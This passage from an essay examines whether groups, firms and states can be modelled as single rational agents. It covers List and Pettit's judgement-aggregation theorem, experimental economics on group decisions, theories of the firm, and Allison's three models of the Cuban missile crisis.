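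Large groups may be more prone to this inconsistency. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views on the first two questions, the majority judgements of a three-judge panel will be inconsistent about 9 per cent of the time. The figure approaches 25 per cent as the number of voters grows, because about a quarter of large groups will have majorities for both a valid contract and a breach, while only about a quarter of the members will accept both. Colleagues who share information and argue with one another won't be this random, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the danger.

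### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit ask what the group would need to be as rational as its members. Its judgements should be complete, so that for each proposition it accepts either that proposition or its negation, and consistent, so that it never accepts both. They should also be deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgements, at least among the propositions under discussion.

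They then set three conditions for the aggregation rule. Universal domain requires the rule to work for any combination of rational members. Anonymity requires it to give every member the same weight. Systematicity requires the group's judgement on a proposition to depend only on members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. For example, if agreement among two thirds of the members settles whether the contract was valid, it must also settle whether damages are due.

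List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet these conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements, provided the agenda includes at least two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. The three judges show why. Two accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes can matter, so the court must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the negation of each, so it holds that the contract was both valid and broken, and also that it was not valid.

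The same argument covers any larger odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, and each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three statements. With an even number of judges, a tie is enough to cause the contradiction. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the result with Arrow's and find that the two are related, but that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

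A group can avoid the contradiction only by giving something up:

| What the group does | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Relies on its members' views falling into line | Universal domain |
| Lets one person or a small body decide | Anonymity |
| Votes on some propositions and derives the others | Systematicity |
| Accepts only what a large enough supermajority supports | Completeness |
| Accepts every majority view and all that follows from them | Consistency |
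| Accepts every majority view but not what follows | Deductive closure |

List and Pettit dismiss the last two, because judgements that clash so openly could hardly guide anyone's actions.

The supermajority needed to guarantee consistency depends on the number of propositions. With k propositions, the group's judgements are guaranteed to be consistent if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so even if each proposition has different opponents, at least one member accepts everything that the group does. That member's judgements are consistent, so the group's are too. But with three propositions and three judges, "more than two thirds" means all three judges, and they don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the court would never decide the case.

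Relying on agreement works if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The person in the middle is then in every majority, and the group adopts that person's views. The three judges can't line up like this. If Judge 3 stands in the middle, the yeses and noes separate on validity and breach, but on damages Judge 3's yes is between two noes. Discussion may bring people closer to such an arrangement, but Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, reports that List and Pettit later saw no good reason to expect this, even on expert panels.

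### Four ways to repair the group, and what they cost

Most groups that have to act can't wait for agreement. The court could vote on validity and breach and then draw the conclusion that follows, but it would award damages although two of the three judges think none are due. List and Pettit give a starker example, in which the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. One doubts the guard would work, another doubts the danger is serious, and the third can't afford the loss. Each accepts the other two premises, so all three premises pass by two votes to one, and the employees give up a pay rise they all wanted to keep.

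Deciding the premises first also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is sure that no damages are due may take that as a reason to doubt that there was a breach. If the court votes only on damages instead, it finds for the defendant but can't say why, so lawyers who read the judgment will not know whether it was because there was no valid contract or because there was no breach.

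A group that decides questions one at a time can treat its earlier decisions as fixed. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three wings of equal size and has ruled out borrowing. One wing wants only the tax cut, one wants only the defence increase, and the third wants both and accepts the cuts that would pay for them. The January and June votes both pass, so the party has to make cuts that two of its wings oppose. If it had voted on other spending first, it would have protected that spending, and could then have passed either the tax cut or the defence increase, whichever came up next, but not both. So a party with the same members could end up with any of three programmes, depending on the order of its votes. Treating earlier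 decisions as fixed also makes it hard to correct an early mistake.

Delegating is faster. A chair or a board of directors can decide for everyone, or step in only when the majorities conflict, and members may keep a right of appeal. The group then makes less use of what its other members know, and is only as consistent as the people in charge. A group can also split the work between specialists, but this can bring back the original problem. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) discusses a case of this kind. Suppose a city lets its engineers decide whether a bridge is unsafe and its lawyers decide whether an unsafe bridge has to close. The engineers think the bridge is unsafe but that the city could keep it open with a warning sign. The lawyers think an unsafe bridge would have to close but that this one is safe. The city closes the bridge, although neither the engineers nor the lawyers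 think it should.

Finally, the members can compare all the provisional majorities, see where they conflict, and discuss which one to change. Pettit favours this method. It lets the judges decide which of their three majority views is weakest, which no formula can do. But it takes time, it may not end in agreement, and some members have to vote against what they believe to keep the court's judgements consistent.

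### Does a group that repairs itself have a mind of its own?

In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit describes some collectives as having minds "starkly discontinuous" with those of their members. For example, someone who asked each of the three employees about the pay sacrifice would hear "no" every time and could easily predict the wrong decision. To predict correctly, they would need to know what each employee thought about the danger, the guard and the money, and how the group combined those views. Two groups whose views match member for member can still reach opposite decisions if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

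List and Pettit accept that a group consists of nothing but its members, organised in a certain way. But they argue that the group's view on a question is not a simple function of its members' views on that question. A group that keeps its judgements consistent will sometimes have to accept what most of its members reject, so they think an observer has to interpret it as an agent with views of its own.

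*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this conclusion does not follow. A group's belief can differ from the majority view, and depend on what members think about other matters, yet still be predictable from facts about the members. The objection seems right if those facts include the members' views on every question and the rule they follow. A clerk who had the employees' nine votes on the premises and knew the procedure could work out the decision. List and Pettit's result then rules out one simple kind of reduction, but not every kind. The result still matters in practice, because an outsider is unlikely to have the nine votes but may well know the company's past decisions.

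Moen objects that members won't always vote honestly. Suppose the court decides the premises first and Judge 1 is determined that the defendant should not pay. If Judge 1 votes honestly that the contract was valid, the court awards damages. If Judge 1 instead votes that it was invalid, there is no longer a majority for validity and the court awards nothing. The court's judgments are then consistent, but it has ruled that the contract was invalid even though two of its three judges believe it was valid.

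Moen gives the example of a party deciding whether to support limits on greenhouse gases. All its members know that emissions cause global warming. Two thirds of them oppose the limits, and they vote to deny the science because denying it makes their position safer. The party officially believes something that every member knows to be false. An observer who treats the party as an agent will expect it to follow the evidence, so Moen thinks the observer will do better by studying the members' motives.

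List and Pettit recognise the problem and show that members have no reason to lie if the group treats each proposition separately, and if extra support for a proposition can never turn the group against it. This is hard to arrange because the propositions that groups care about are usually connected. The alternative is to get members to care more about giving the right reasons than about the outcome, for instance by making honesty a source of esteem. Moen replies that a theory meant to predict real groups can't depend on such well-behaved members.

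This argument is strong for groups whose members have a lot at stake in one decision. It is weaker for a court with a reputation to protect, or for a firm whose staff do not feel strongly about most of what they decide. A person can also deny an awkward fact and remain fairly predictable. Moen answers that a person's denial does not come from several agents inside them outmanoeuvring one another, so it needs a different explanation from a group's denial. Either way, a modeller should check what members would gain by misreporting their views before relying on an organisation's official statements.

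Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's conditions are not a natural description of how groups work. Real groups often argue and change their minds before they vote, so a theorem about fixed opinions cannot show how often they reach inconsistent judgements.

### How consistent people are

The claim that groups are less consistent than individuals also depends on how consistent individuals are. Economists test this by giving someone a series of budgets, each with different prices, and recording what they choose. If no choice conflicts with another, directly or through a chain of other choices, some utility function fits them all.

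When choices conflict, the economist Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how badly. It is the largest fraction of each budget that we can count without finding a conflict. Ann and Ben, the coffee grower and the dairy farmer, twice spent 60 between them when the bundle they turned down would have cost 57. If we count only 95 per cent of their budget, or 57, the rejected bundle no longer costs less than the budget, and the conflict disappears. The pair score 0.95, although each of them alone scores 1.

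A high score on a short test means little, because a shopper who divided the 60 at random would avoid a conflict on these two budgets eight times out of nine. A perfect score on a long test doesn't prove much wisdom either, since someone who spends everything on coffee at any price will get one. It also doesn't show that the person maximises expected utility, which is a stricter requirement.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Who Is (More) Rational?* and found that scores varied markedly between and within social groups. Households whose members scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. An early version of the paper reports that people with more income or education were more consistent than those with less, men more than women, and the young more than the old. The link with wealth could run in either direction, because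 people with money get more practice handling it.

So whether a board is less consistent than a person depends partly on which person. It may also depend on the type of choice, since someone who invests carefully can still shop carelessly. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) examines whether consistency depends on the type of choice, using data from both experiments and shop scanners.

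### Small groups in experiments

Researchers have compared groups with individuals by giving both the same task. Typically, two or three people discuss a decision, choose together, and play against another group or person. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews economists' findings, mostly from laboratories, and concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reaches much the same conclusion from 25 years of studies.

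The standard prediction assumes that each player wants as much money as possible and expects the others to want the same. Four of the games that Kugler and colleagues review show the pattern. The results for individuals in the first three rows come from earlier experiments.

| Game | Standard prediction | Individuals | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: one side proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses | Offer almost nothing | Offered 40% on average | Offered less |
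| Trust: one side sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other may return some | Send nothing | Sent about half | Sent less |
| Centipede: two sides take turns to stop or continue, while the total grows | Stop at once | Stopped at once in 37 of 662 games | Stopped earlier |
| Guessing: pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a fraction of the average (usually two thirds) wins | Pick 0 | Moved towards 0 over four rounds | Same at first, then lower |

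The guessing game shows most clearly that groups can reason better than individuals. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guesses at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone works this out and guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Groups' first guesses were no lower than individuals', but groups learned faster, and larger groups learned faster than smaller ones.

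In the other games, groups may reason better, care less about the other side, or trust it less. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler and their colleagues found in nearly all their studies that groups betray more often than individuals. People in a group can support one another in being selfish, and they tend to expect the worst of another group. In one experiment, a single member who wanted to betray got the whole group to do so in more than half the cases. Groups' offers in an ultimatum game depended most on their most competitive members. Some of these groups may have looked more like the textbook player because they followed the member who most resembled one.

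Small changes in design can remove or reverse the effect. In a game where one side decides how much to give away, pairs gave more than individuals in one experiment, and groups of three gave less in another. The pairs talked face to face and had to collect their payment at the front of the room, whereas the groups of three talked by computer. When groups played employers who set a wage, they paid less than individuals only if they communicated by computer. Groups have also overbid more than individuals in some auctions and less in other contests. In one market game, groups were further than individuals from the standard prediction.

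### Selfish is not the same as consistent

Most of these results concern selfishness and strategy, and give little evidence about consistency. Someone who always gives away half may be perfectly consistent, with a utility function that values fairness. A group that keeps everything is no more consistent, though it fits the textbook model of a selfish agent better. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may be closer to the economist's ideal than any human is. That could be true of the firm's selfishness and strategy even if it often contradicts itself.

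Kugler and colleagues review fewer studies that test consistency itself, and the results are mixed. In experiments on risky choices, groups made fewer errors than individuals when updating probabilities and chose plainly worse options less often, and error rates were lower in larger groups. But another study found no sign that groups came closer than individuals to maximising expected utility. It is also unclear whether groups take more risks than individuals. Several studies found them more cautious, one found no difference, and one found them bolder.

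When groups and individuals chose between imaginary job applicants, the groups were more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the first two. This resembles the points system's switch from Madrid to Lisbon for the office after Paris fell in the rankings, but these groups decided by discussion, without a formula. Groups were also more willing than individuals to put more money into a failing project.

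How well a group does seems to depend on whether the right answer is easy to recognise once somebody has said it. If it is, one member who sees it can convince the others, and the group usually does better than its average member and sometimes better than its best. The right answer is easy to recognise when the group is looking for a pricing error in a spreadsheet, but mostly not when it is deciding whether to promote someone or go to war.

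### From three people to a large organisation

Kugler and colleagues limit their review to experiments on groups without internal conflicts over payoffs, so when a group earned more, nobody in it had a reason to object. Few organisations have this advantage. In a firm, the sales department may earn bonuses for signing contracts that the service department will struggle to fulfil, and this conflict of interests gives members a reason to misreport their views.

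Knowledge is also harder to combine in a large organisation. Even in small groups, people tend to repeat what everyone already knows and leave out what only one of them knows. Members of a small group can at least ask each other questions, but in a large organisation an engineer in one country may never learn that a colleague in another needed a fact the engineer took for granted.

The field studies that Kugler and colleagues include give less support to the idea that groups are better. Mutual funds run by teams performed about as well as those run by one manager. Investment clubs were more drawn than individuals to shares with a good story behind them, although this did not improve their returns. But groups that bet on when the ice would break up in Alaska each year came closer to the right date than individuals did. All of these groups were still fairly small and had one clear task.

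The laboratory results probably carry over best to a board, a cabinet or a monetary policy committee that meets in one room. In an experiment designed to resemble a central bank, groups made better and faster decisions than individuals. The results probably apply less well to a whole firm. Charness and Sutter, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), describe firms as often "interacting and overlapping groups". One committee may approve a new branch, a second may freeze hiring, and a third may promise customers that the branch will open in June. Each could have discussed its own question better than one person would have, but unless somebody compares the three decisions, the firm may promise a branch that it has no staff to run.

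## How far firms and states act as one agent

A firm can promise to open a branch that it has no staff to run, even if every committee involved reasoned well. A record of the firm's choices would show that something had gone wrong, but to find out what, and whether it will happen again, an analyst has to look at who in the firm decides, who has to obey, and who can speak for everyone else.

### Who decides, and by which rules

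French set out his idea of a corporation's internal decision structure in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). The organisation chart shows the posts, their ranks and who reports to whom. What he calls recognition rules, usually found in the corporation's charter and policies, determine when a decision counts as the corporation's own.

In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives vote on whether the company will join a uranium cartel, using many reports from lower ranks. One of them may vote yes for a private reason, such as a bribe. But if the vote follows the rules and fits company policy, French would say that Gulf Oil decided to join for the business reasons in the reports.

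The structure also separates what a firm does from what people do on its premises. A driver who smuggles cigarettes in a company lorry uses the firm's time and property, but no rule makes the driver's plan the firm's. A mob has no such rules, so we can't settle whether a man who robbed a shop was acting for it.

An organisation chart can mislead an outsider about who makes a firm's decisions. An investment committee may formally decide where to open branches, while everyone at the firm knows that it approves whatever the founder's daughter has already agreed with the bank. A modeller who had only the chart would study the wrong people. French could reply that deferring to her is an unwritten recognition rule, but an analyst would then have to learn the rules by watching decisions being made, which outsiders can seldom do.

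An organisation also depends on people to carry out its decisions. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, observed in 1938 that good organisations do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) contrasts this with most economic models of organisations, in which the boss chooses something "and then it just happens".

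### Traffic, markets and spokespeople

Suppose an ambulance is trying to cross a city at rush hour. Each driver only wants to get home, and most would let it through if they had room. But whichever street it takes, cars fill the gap ahead of it, so from a helicopter the traffic might seem to be trying to stop it.

A market is a harder case. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, people drink less, and the remaining coffee goes to those who will pay most for it. If the government caps the price, queues form and sellers start to favour their friends. The market seems to pursue a balance between supply and demand, and to find another way to reach it when the price cannot rise, though its buyers and sellers need not share any aim.

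Pettit (2014), in *How to tell if a group is an agent*, uses cases like these to argue that watching a group from outside cannot establish that it is an agent, because its members are agents themselves and their separate purposes may explain everything we see. We can learn whether a single human being is an agent both by watching and by talking to them, but Pettit thinks that in practice only evidence of dealings with a group, direct or indirect, can show that it is one. The group has to speak with one voice, make promises and keep them.

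Suppose a dairy asks a supermarket whether it will take 10,000 litres of milk a day from March, and a buyer for the supermarket says yes. In February the buyer leaves for another job. If the warehouse staff still unload the milk in March, the accounts department pays for it, and a new buyer who dislikes the deal honours it anyway, then the dairy was dealing with the firm and not only with the first buyer. If the supermarket can't take the milk, it may still apologise and offer compensation, which a market can't do. To make commitments like this, a group also needs a way to keep its answers consistent, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another.

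Ant colonies test the argument because they never promise anything. When an experimenter breaks open a nest of *Temnothorax* ants, scouts inspect other sites and lead nestmates to the good ones. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals*, offered ants two nests, one darker and the other with a better entrance, and sometimes added an inferior third. The extra nest shifted the preferences of single ants, which is called the decoy effect, but not those of whole colonies. Human groups choosing between job applicants did show the effect.

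A colony still finds a suitable home when experimenters move the sites or change their quality. The traffic fails this kind of test, since it would behave in the same way if the ambulance were a delivery van. The market does respond to interference, so the test alone does not distinguish it from the colony. The difference may be that natural selection shaped the ants' habits for the success of the colony, whereas nothing has shaped coffee drinkers to keep the coffee market in balance. Pettit's test seems better as a way of recognising human group agents than as a definition of a group agent.

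Secretive organisations are less of a problem for this approach than they first appear. In the early 1990s, executives of five companies secretly fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. The price alone would not have proved this, because an ordinary market with few sellers can produce the same pattern. But the FBI had an informant at one of the companies and recorded the executives agreeing on prices and dividing up sales. The recordings are evidence of promises, though the promises were between members. Whether the cartel was an agent, or only a pact among five companies, depends on what happened when a member wanted to cheat.

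The test works less well for an underground group whose cells never speak to outsiders or to each other. If the cells carried out attacks in three cities at the same minute, most investigators would infer a common plan without any statement from the group. The opposite case is a government in exile, which speaks with one voice when it issues statements and signs declarations, but has no police and almost nobody else to carry out what it says.

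### The firm as a web of contracts

Many economists deny that a firm is an agent at all. In the classic statement of this view, *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) call the firm a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among workers, lenders, suppliers, shareholders and customers. These people have conflicting objectives, which the contracts bring into some kind of balance. Jensen and Meckling therefore liken a firm's behaviour to that of a market, and think it is as mistaken to see a firm as a person with motives as it would be to see the wheat market that way. They extend the definition to universities, cities and the US federal government.

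Their theory uses the word "agent" in a different sense. In economics, an agent is often someone who makes decisions on behalf of another person, the principal, as managers do for shareholders. Suppose a grander office would cost the firm 100 and is worth 30 to the manager. A manager who owned the whole firm would bear the full cost and refuse it, but one who owned a tenth of the shares would bear only 10 and buy it.

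Shareholders can limit such waste by paying for audits, and managers can spend money on guarantees of good conduct. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of these two expenses and the loss that remains. If audits costing 5 reduce waste from 20 to 8, the agency cost is 13, and stopping the last 8 may not be worth the expense. The firm then earns less than it would under a sole owner who ran it, although nobody has made a mistake. A firm that falls short of maximum profit therefore differs from a single owner, but the shortfall is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

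Lawyers have objected that the contracts in this picture are partly imaginary. According to *Against Corporate Contractualism*, the corporation legally stands between managers and shareholders, so managers have no direct agency relationship with shareholders. Langlois (2019) concedes that voluntary contracts alone could not create a corporation, but maintains that it is still "nothing but" cooperation among individuals who hold rights. List and Pettit could accept that description and still hold that cooperation organised in the right way amounts to an agent.

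Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, replies to the sceptics that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are conversable agents, and all conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. He also denies, in *How to tell if a group is an agent*, that such groups are merely fronts for individuals. This answers the comparison with a wheat market, since a firm routinely signs leases, disputes invoices and admits faults, which a market cannot do. A firm can be composed of contracts and still be an agent, provided that the contracts commit people to acting on decisions reached in the firm's name.

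The reply only partly helps with prediction, because a firm could honour every contract it signed and still change its aims each year. Its partners could rely on its promises, but its past moves would tell a rival little about its next one.

### A coalition whose goals shift

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that people have goals but "collectivities of people do not". They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others whose conflicts never fully disappear. The firm can operate without settling these conflicts, partly by pursuing different goals at different times. It may build up stock after a year of complaints about late deliveries, then run the stock down after a bad set of accounts. Its targets also rise and fall with its past results.

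In Cyert and March's theory, the bargaining that holds the coalition together also sets its goals. People join in return for money, authority or a promise about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The school then has a new goal, which will probably last as long as the majority does. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

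Conflict affects what a firm believes as well as what it wants. Suppose the sales team expects 1,000 orders but always reports 1,200, so that the factory will never run short. The factory's managers learn to divide the forecast by 1.2. When a new sales manager honestly reports 1,000, they make only 833 units, and the firm runs out of stock even though the forecast was right. Cyert and March anticipated this pattern of bias and correction, which economists began to model in detail about twenty years later.

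The economist Herbert Simon, who worked with March, was more interested in how organisations make up for the mental limits of their members. Gibbons associates Simon with the question of why organisations are more rational than their members, and March with the question of why they are less rational. Gibbons thinks the same organisation can be both, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organisations.

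The coalition view is a serious alternative to modelling a firm as a profit maximiser. It gives the firm several targets, such as last year's profit, market share and no redundancies at the old factory, and predicts that the firm will act on whichever it has most recently missed. It also predicts sudden policy changes when the coalition's membership changes, even if nothing has happened in the market.

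### How closely firms pursue profit

Prices in chain stores provide unusually good evidence of how far a firm acts as one agent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, studied 73 American chains selling food, medicines and general goods. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although the shops differed widely in their customers' incomes and in the competition nearby. They estimated how sensitive demand was to price in each shop, and calculated that the median chain was giving up about $16 million of profit a year by not adjusting its prices locally.

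Yet the differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximisation would predict. So a model of a profit-seeking chain would predict its general price level fairly well, but not the price of yoghurt in one poor district. People in the industry attributed the uniform prices to managers' inertia and worries about the brand. The estimated loss from uniform pricing may be too high if local pricing would anger customers or require a lot of extra staff. Uniform pricing is also a sign of strong central control, since hundreds of shops follow a single decision, so these chains look more unified than profit-maximising.

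Scale seems to matter too. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, compared the bids of electricity producers in Texas with the bids that would have earned them the most. Producers with a lot at stake came close to those bids, while smaller ones fell far short. A large producer can afford a trading desk, and perhaps a small one loses too little from bad bids to justify paying for better ones.

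Some firms forgo large profits for years. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. The advice was mostly routine, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The owners appeared to want profit, but hadn't known about some of these practices or hadn't believed they would pay. On the intentional stance, this is a failure of belief rather than a sign that the firms had some other goal.

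In other cases it is unclear what goal the firm is pursuing. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, and 78 per cent said they would give up some of the firm's long-term value to report smoother earnings, though most would give up only a little. Still, smooth earnings are worth more to an executive whose job depends on the next quarter than to a shareholder who can hold the shares for ten years.

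*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked top managers as they moved between companies. How much a firm invested and borrowed depended partly on who was in charge, and managers took their habits with them. List's remark that a profit-maximising firm may be a better textbook agent than any human is therefore safest when applied to large firms making frequent decisions with clear financial results. A modeller studying a merger or a change of strategy will probably do better to start with the chief executive.

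### Is the state a person?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) and *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states are agents and, in some sense, persons. Like List, he bases this partly on the success of explanations that appeal to what states want and believe.

Wendt also draws on French's account of decision structures. A state's rules make cooperation among its officials routine and authorise certain people to act in its name. These rules outlast the people who act under them. No citizen of the United States from 1789 is alive, but the country still has a president, a Senate and debts that earlier governments incurred. Wendt separates three claims that calling a state a "person" might involve. He is confident that states have intentions, thinks they can reasonably be compared to superorganisms such as beehives,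 and is much less sure that they could have anything like consciousness.

Colin Wight argues in *State Agency* (2004) that only people act. He sees the state as a structure that gives some of them special powers, so when a country declares war, particular officials are using the powers of their posts. Patrick Jackson, in *Hegel's House* (2004), holds that humans and states alike become persons through the practice of treating them as persons. Iver Neumann, in *Beware of Organicism* (2004), warns against comparing states to living bodies and prefers to think of a state's self as a story that people tell about it.

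Wight's is the most important of these objections for forecasting, because a forecaster who accepts it will look for the official who holds the relevant power before asking what the country wants. Wendt's view tends to lead forecasters to take these steps in the opposite order. There is no general way to settle which order works better, but a well-documented crisis shows where each succeeds.

### Three accounts of the Cuban missile crisis

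In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and after thirteen days of danger the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Graham Allison, in *Essence of Decision* (1971), explained these events three times, with a different model each time:

- *The rational actor.* Each state is one decision-maker that compares its options and picks the best for its goals.
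- *Organisational process.* A state is a loose set of large organisations, each of which mostly does what its routines prepare it to do.
- *Governmental politics.* Policy is the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence.

Each model makes sense of facts that are awkward for at least one of the others.

| What happened | Model that explains it best | Explanation |
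|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union sent the missiles | Rational actor | They brought many more American cities within range, at less cost than building long-range missiles, and might deter an invasion of Cuba |
| The United States chose a blockade from among the options | Rational actor | It was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an attack, and left Khrushchev to make the next move |
| Soviet crews built the sites without camouflage, in the same layout as at home | Organisational process | The crews followed their standard instructions, though others had shipped the missiles in great secrecy |
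| Ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight | Organisational process | The CIA and the Air Force were arguing over who should fly the plane |
| An air strike, popular with Kennedy's advisers at first, lost support | Governmental politics | Robert Kennedy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for the blockade against the military chiefs |

The third row is the strongest evidence against treating the Soviet Union as a single mind. A unified agent that wanted secrecy would not hide the missiles at sea and then leave them in plain view on land. An American analyst who assumed the Soviet Union was one agent could have concluded that Moscow wanted the missiles to be found, and might have spent days trying to work out what message it was sending.

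On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without approval from Moscow. That evening, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Only a few of the president's advisers knew about this promise, and the United States removed the missiles the following April. The Soviet Union therefore failed to control its own officers on the same day that the United States made a promise it later kept.

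Allison's second and third models also have weaknesses. Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), objected that a president picks the senior officials and decides whose advice counts, so their disputes matter less than Allison suggests. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found the model of governmental politics too complicated to yield clear predictions. An analyst who can appeal to a dozen officials, each with several motives, can explain almost any outcome once it is known. The rational actor model is much easier to use, and an analyst who asked only whether Washington would tolerate the missiles hardly needed more.

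### Are states usually rational?

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, in *How States Think* (2023), claim that states are rational most of the time. They reject expected utility as the standard of rationality because leaders in a crisis rarely know the probabilities. Instead, they count a decision as rational, whatever its result, if it meets two conditions. It must rest on a credible theory of international politics, meaning one with realistic assumptions, sound logic and some supporting evidence. It must also come out of real deliberation, in which the main policymakers argue openly and someone with authority then settles the matter.

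They apply it to ten decisions, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the American handling of the missile crisis, and judge all ten rational. One of the four failures they also describe is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they say relied on theories that were not credible, such as the idea that democracy imposed by force would spread from country to country.

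Judging a decision by how people reached it is sensible, since a good decision can turn out badly. But ten cases selected for discussion can't show what states do most of the time, which would require something like a random sample of decisions, including routine ones. The standard is also easy to meet. Scholars of international relations have produced some theories that support attack and others that support restraint, so a government can often find a respectable one to justify what it already wants to do. Mearsheimer and Rosato also count Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as rational, although outsiders in 2023 knew little about how openly anyone in Moscow had debated it.

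Even if they are right, a state that is rational in this sense need not have stable goals. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each government could have acted on a credible theory after a proper debate, but an observer who fitted a single utility function to the whole record would find that the country had reversed its preference three times.

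### Bargaining with a state while recruiting its officials

An outsider can negotiate with a state as a whole while making private offers to its members, which is rarely possible with a person. During the missile crisis, the United States bargained with the Soviet Union using information from a Soviet officer. American analysts identified the weapons in the photographs partly with the help of Soviet missile manuals that Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had passed to the British and the Americans. Soviet police arrested him on 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade.

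A government and one of its officials may want very different prices for the same secret. Suppose the government would want concessions worth 100 million for the plans of a new radar, and an official with access to them is offered 1 million. If the official has a one in ten chance of being caught, and punishment would be as bad as losing 5 million, the expected loss is 0.5 million and the offer is tempting. If better security raises the chance to three in ten, the expected loss becomes 1.5 million, and a purely self-interested official refuses. The official's price also rises with loyalty and falls with resentment.

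An outsider who modelled the state as one agent would put the cost of the plans at 100 million and miss the cheaper route entirely. If the model contained only officials, the outsider would have trouble with the negotiations, which require judging whether the government will keep its word after everyone who negotiated has retired. The outsider needs both models, and has to watch how dealings with officials affect dealings with the state, and the reverse. Someone who bribes a general to weaken an army may later want a ceasefire from the same government, and find that it can no longer make the army observe one. Firms face the same problem on a smaller scale when a supplier bribes a purchasing manager.

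### What puts a firm or a state high or low

Five features do most of the work in deciding how far one agent is a good model of an organisation.

| Feature | Ranks high | Ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure | People agree on what the organisation has decided, even if they dislike it | Two bodies each claim the last word |
| Control over members | Staff carry out decisions they opposed | Departments ignore orders or bargain over each one |
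| One voice | A statement by an authorised person binds the rest | Ministers contradict one another and nobody withdraws anything |
| Memory | New staff consult files, contracts and precedents | Knowledge leaves with the people who had it |
| Survival of turnover | Policies and promises outlast the person in charge | Each new chief starts again |

An organisation can rank high on one feature and low on another. A dictatorship may have a clear procedure, a single voice and firm control, yet depend heavily on one person. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found that economic growth often changed after leaders died in office from illness or accident. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer institutions constrain a leader. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a country's votes at the United Nations tended to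 shift when a new leader depended on different social groups from the previous one, but less so in democracies. So a modeller can assume with more confidence that a state's goal will survive a change of leader if the state is a democracy, although the Paris agreement shows that some policies change anyway.

Firms vary at least as much. A start-up with a forceful founder and ten employees may act almost exactly as the founder wishes, and collapse when the founder leaves. An old insurance company may change little under a new chief executive. In many franchise chains, the shops share a name and a menu but separate owners set the prices, so "the chain raised its prices" can describe hundreds of independent decisions. At the supermarket chains, by contrast, a single head office set the uniform prices.

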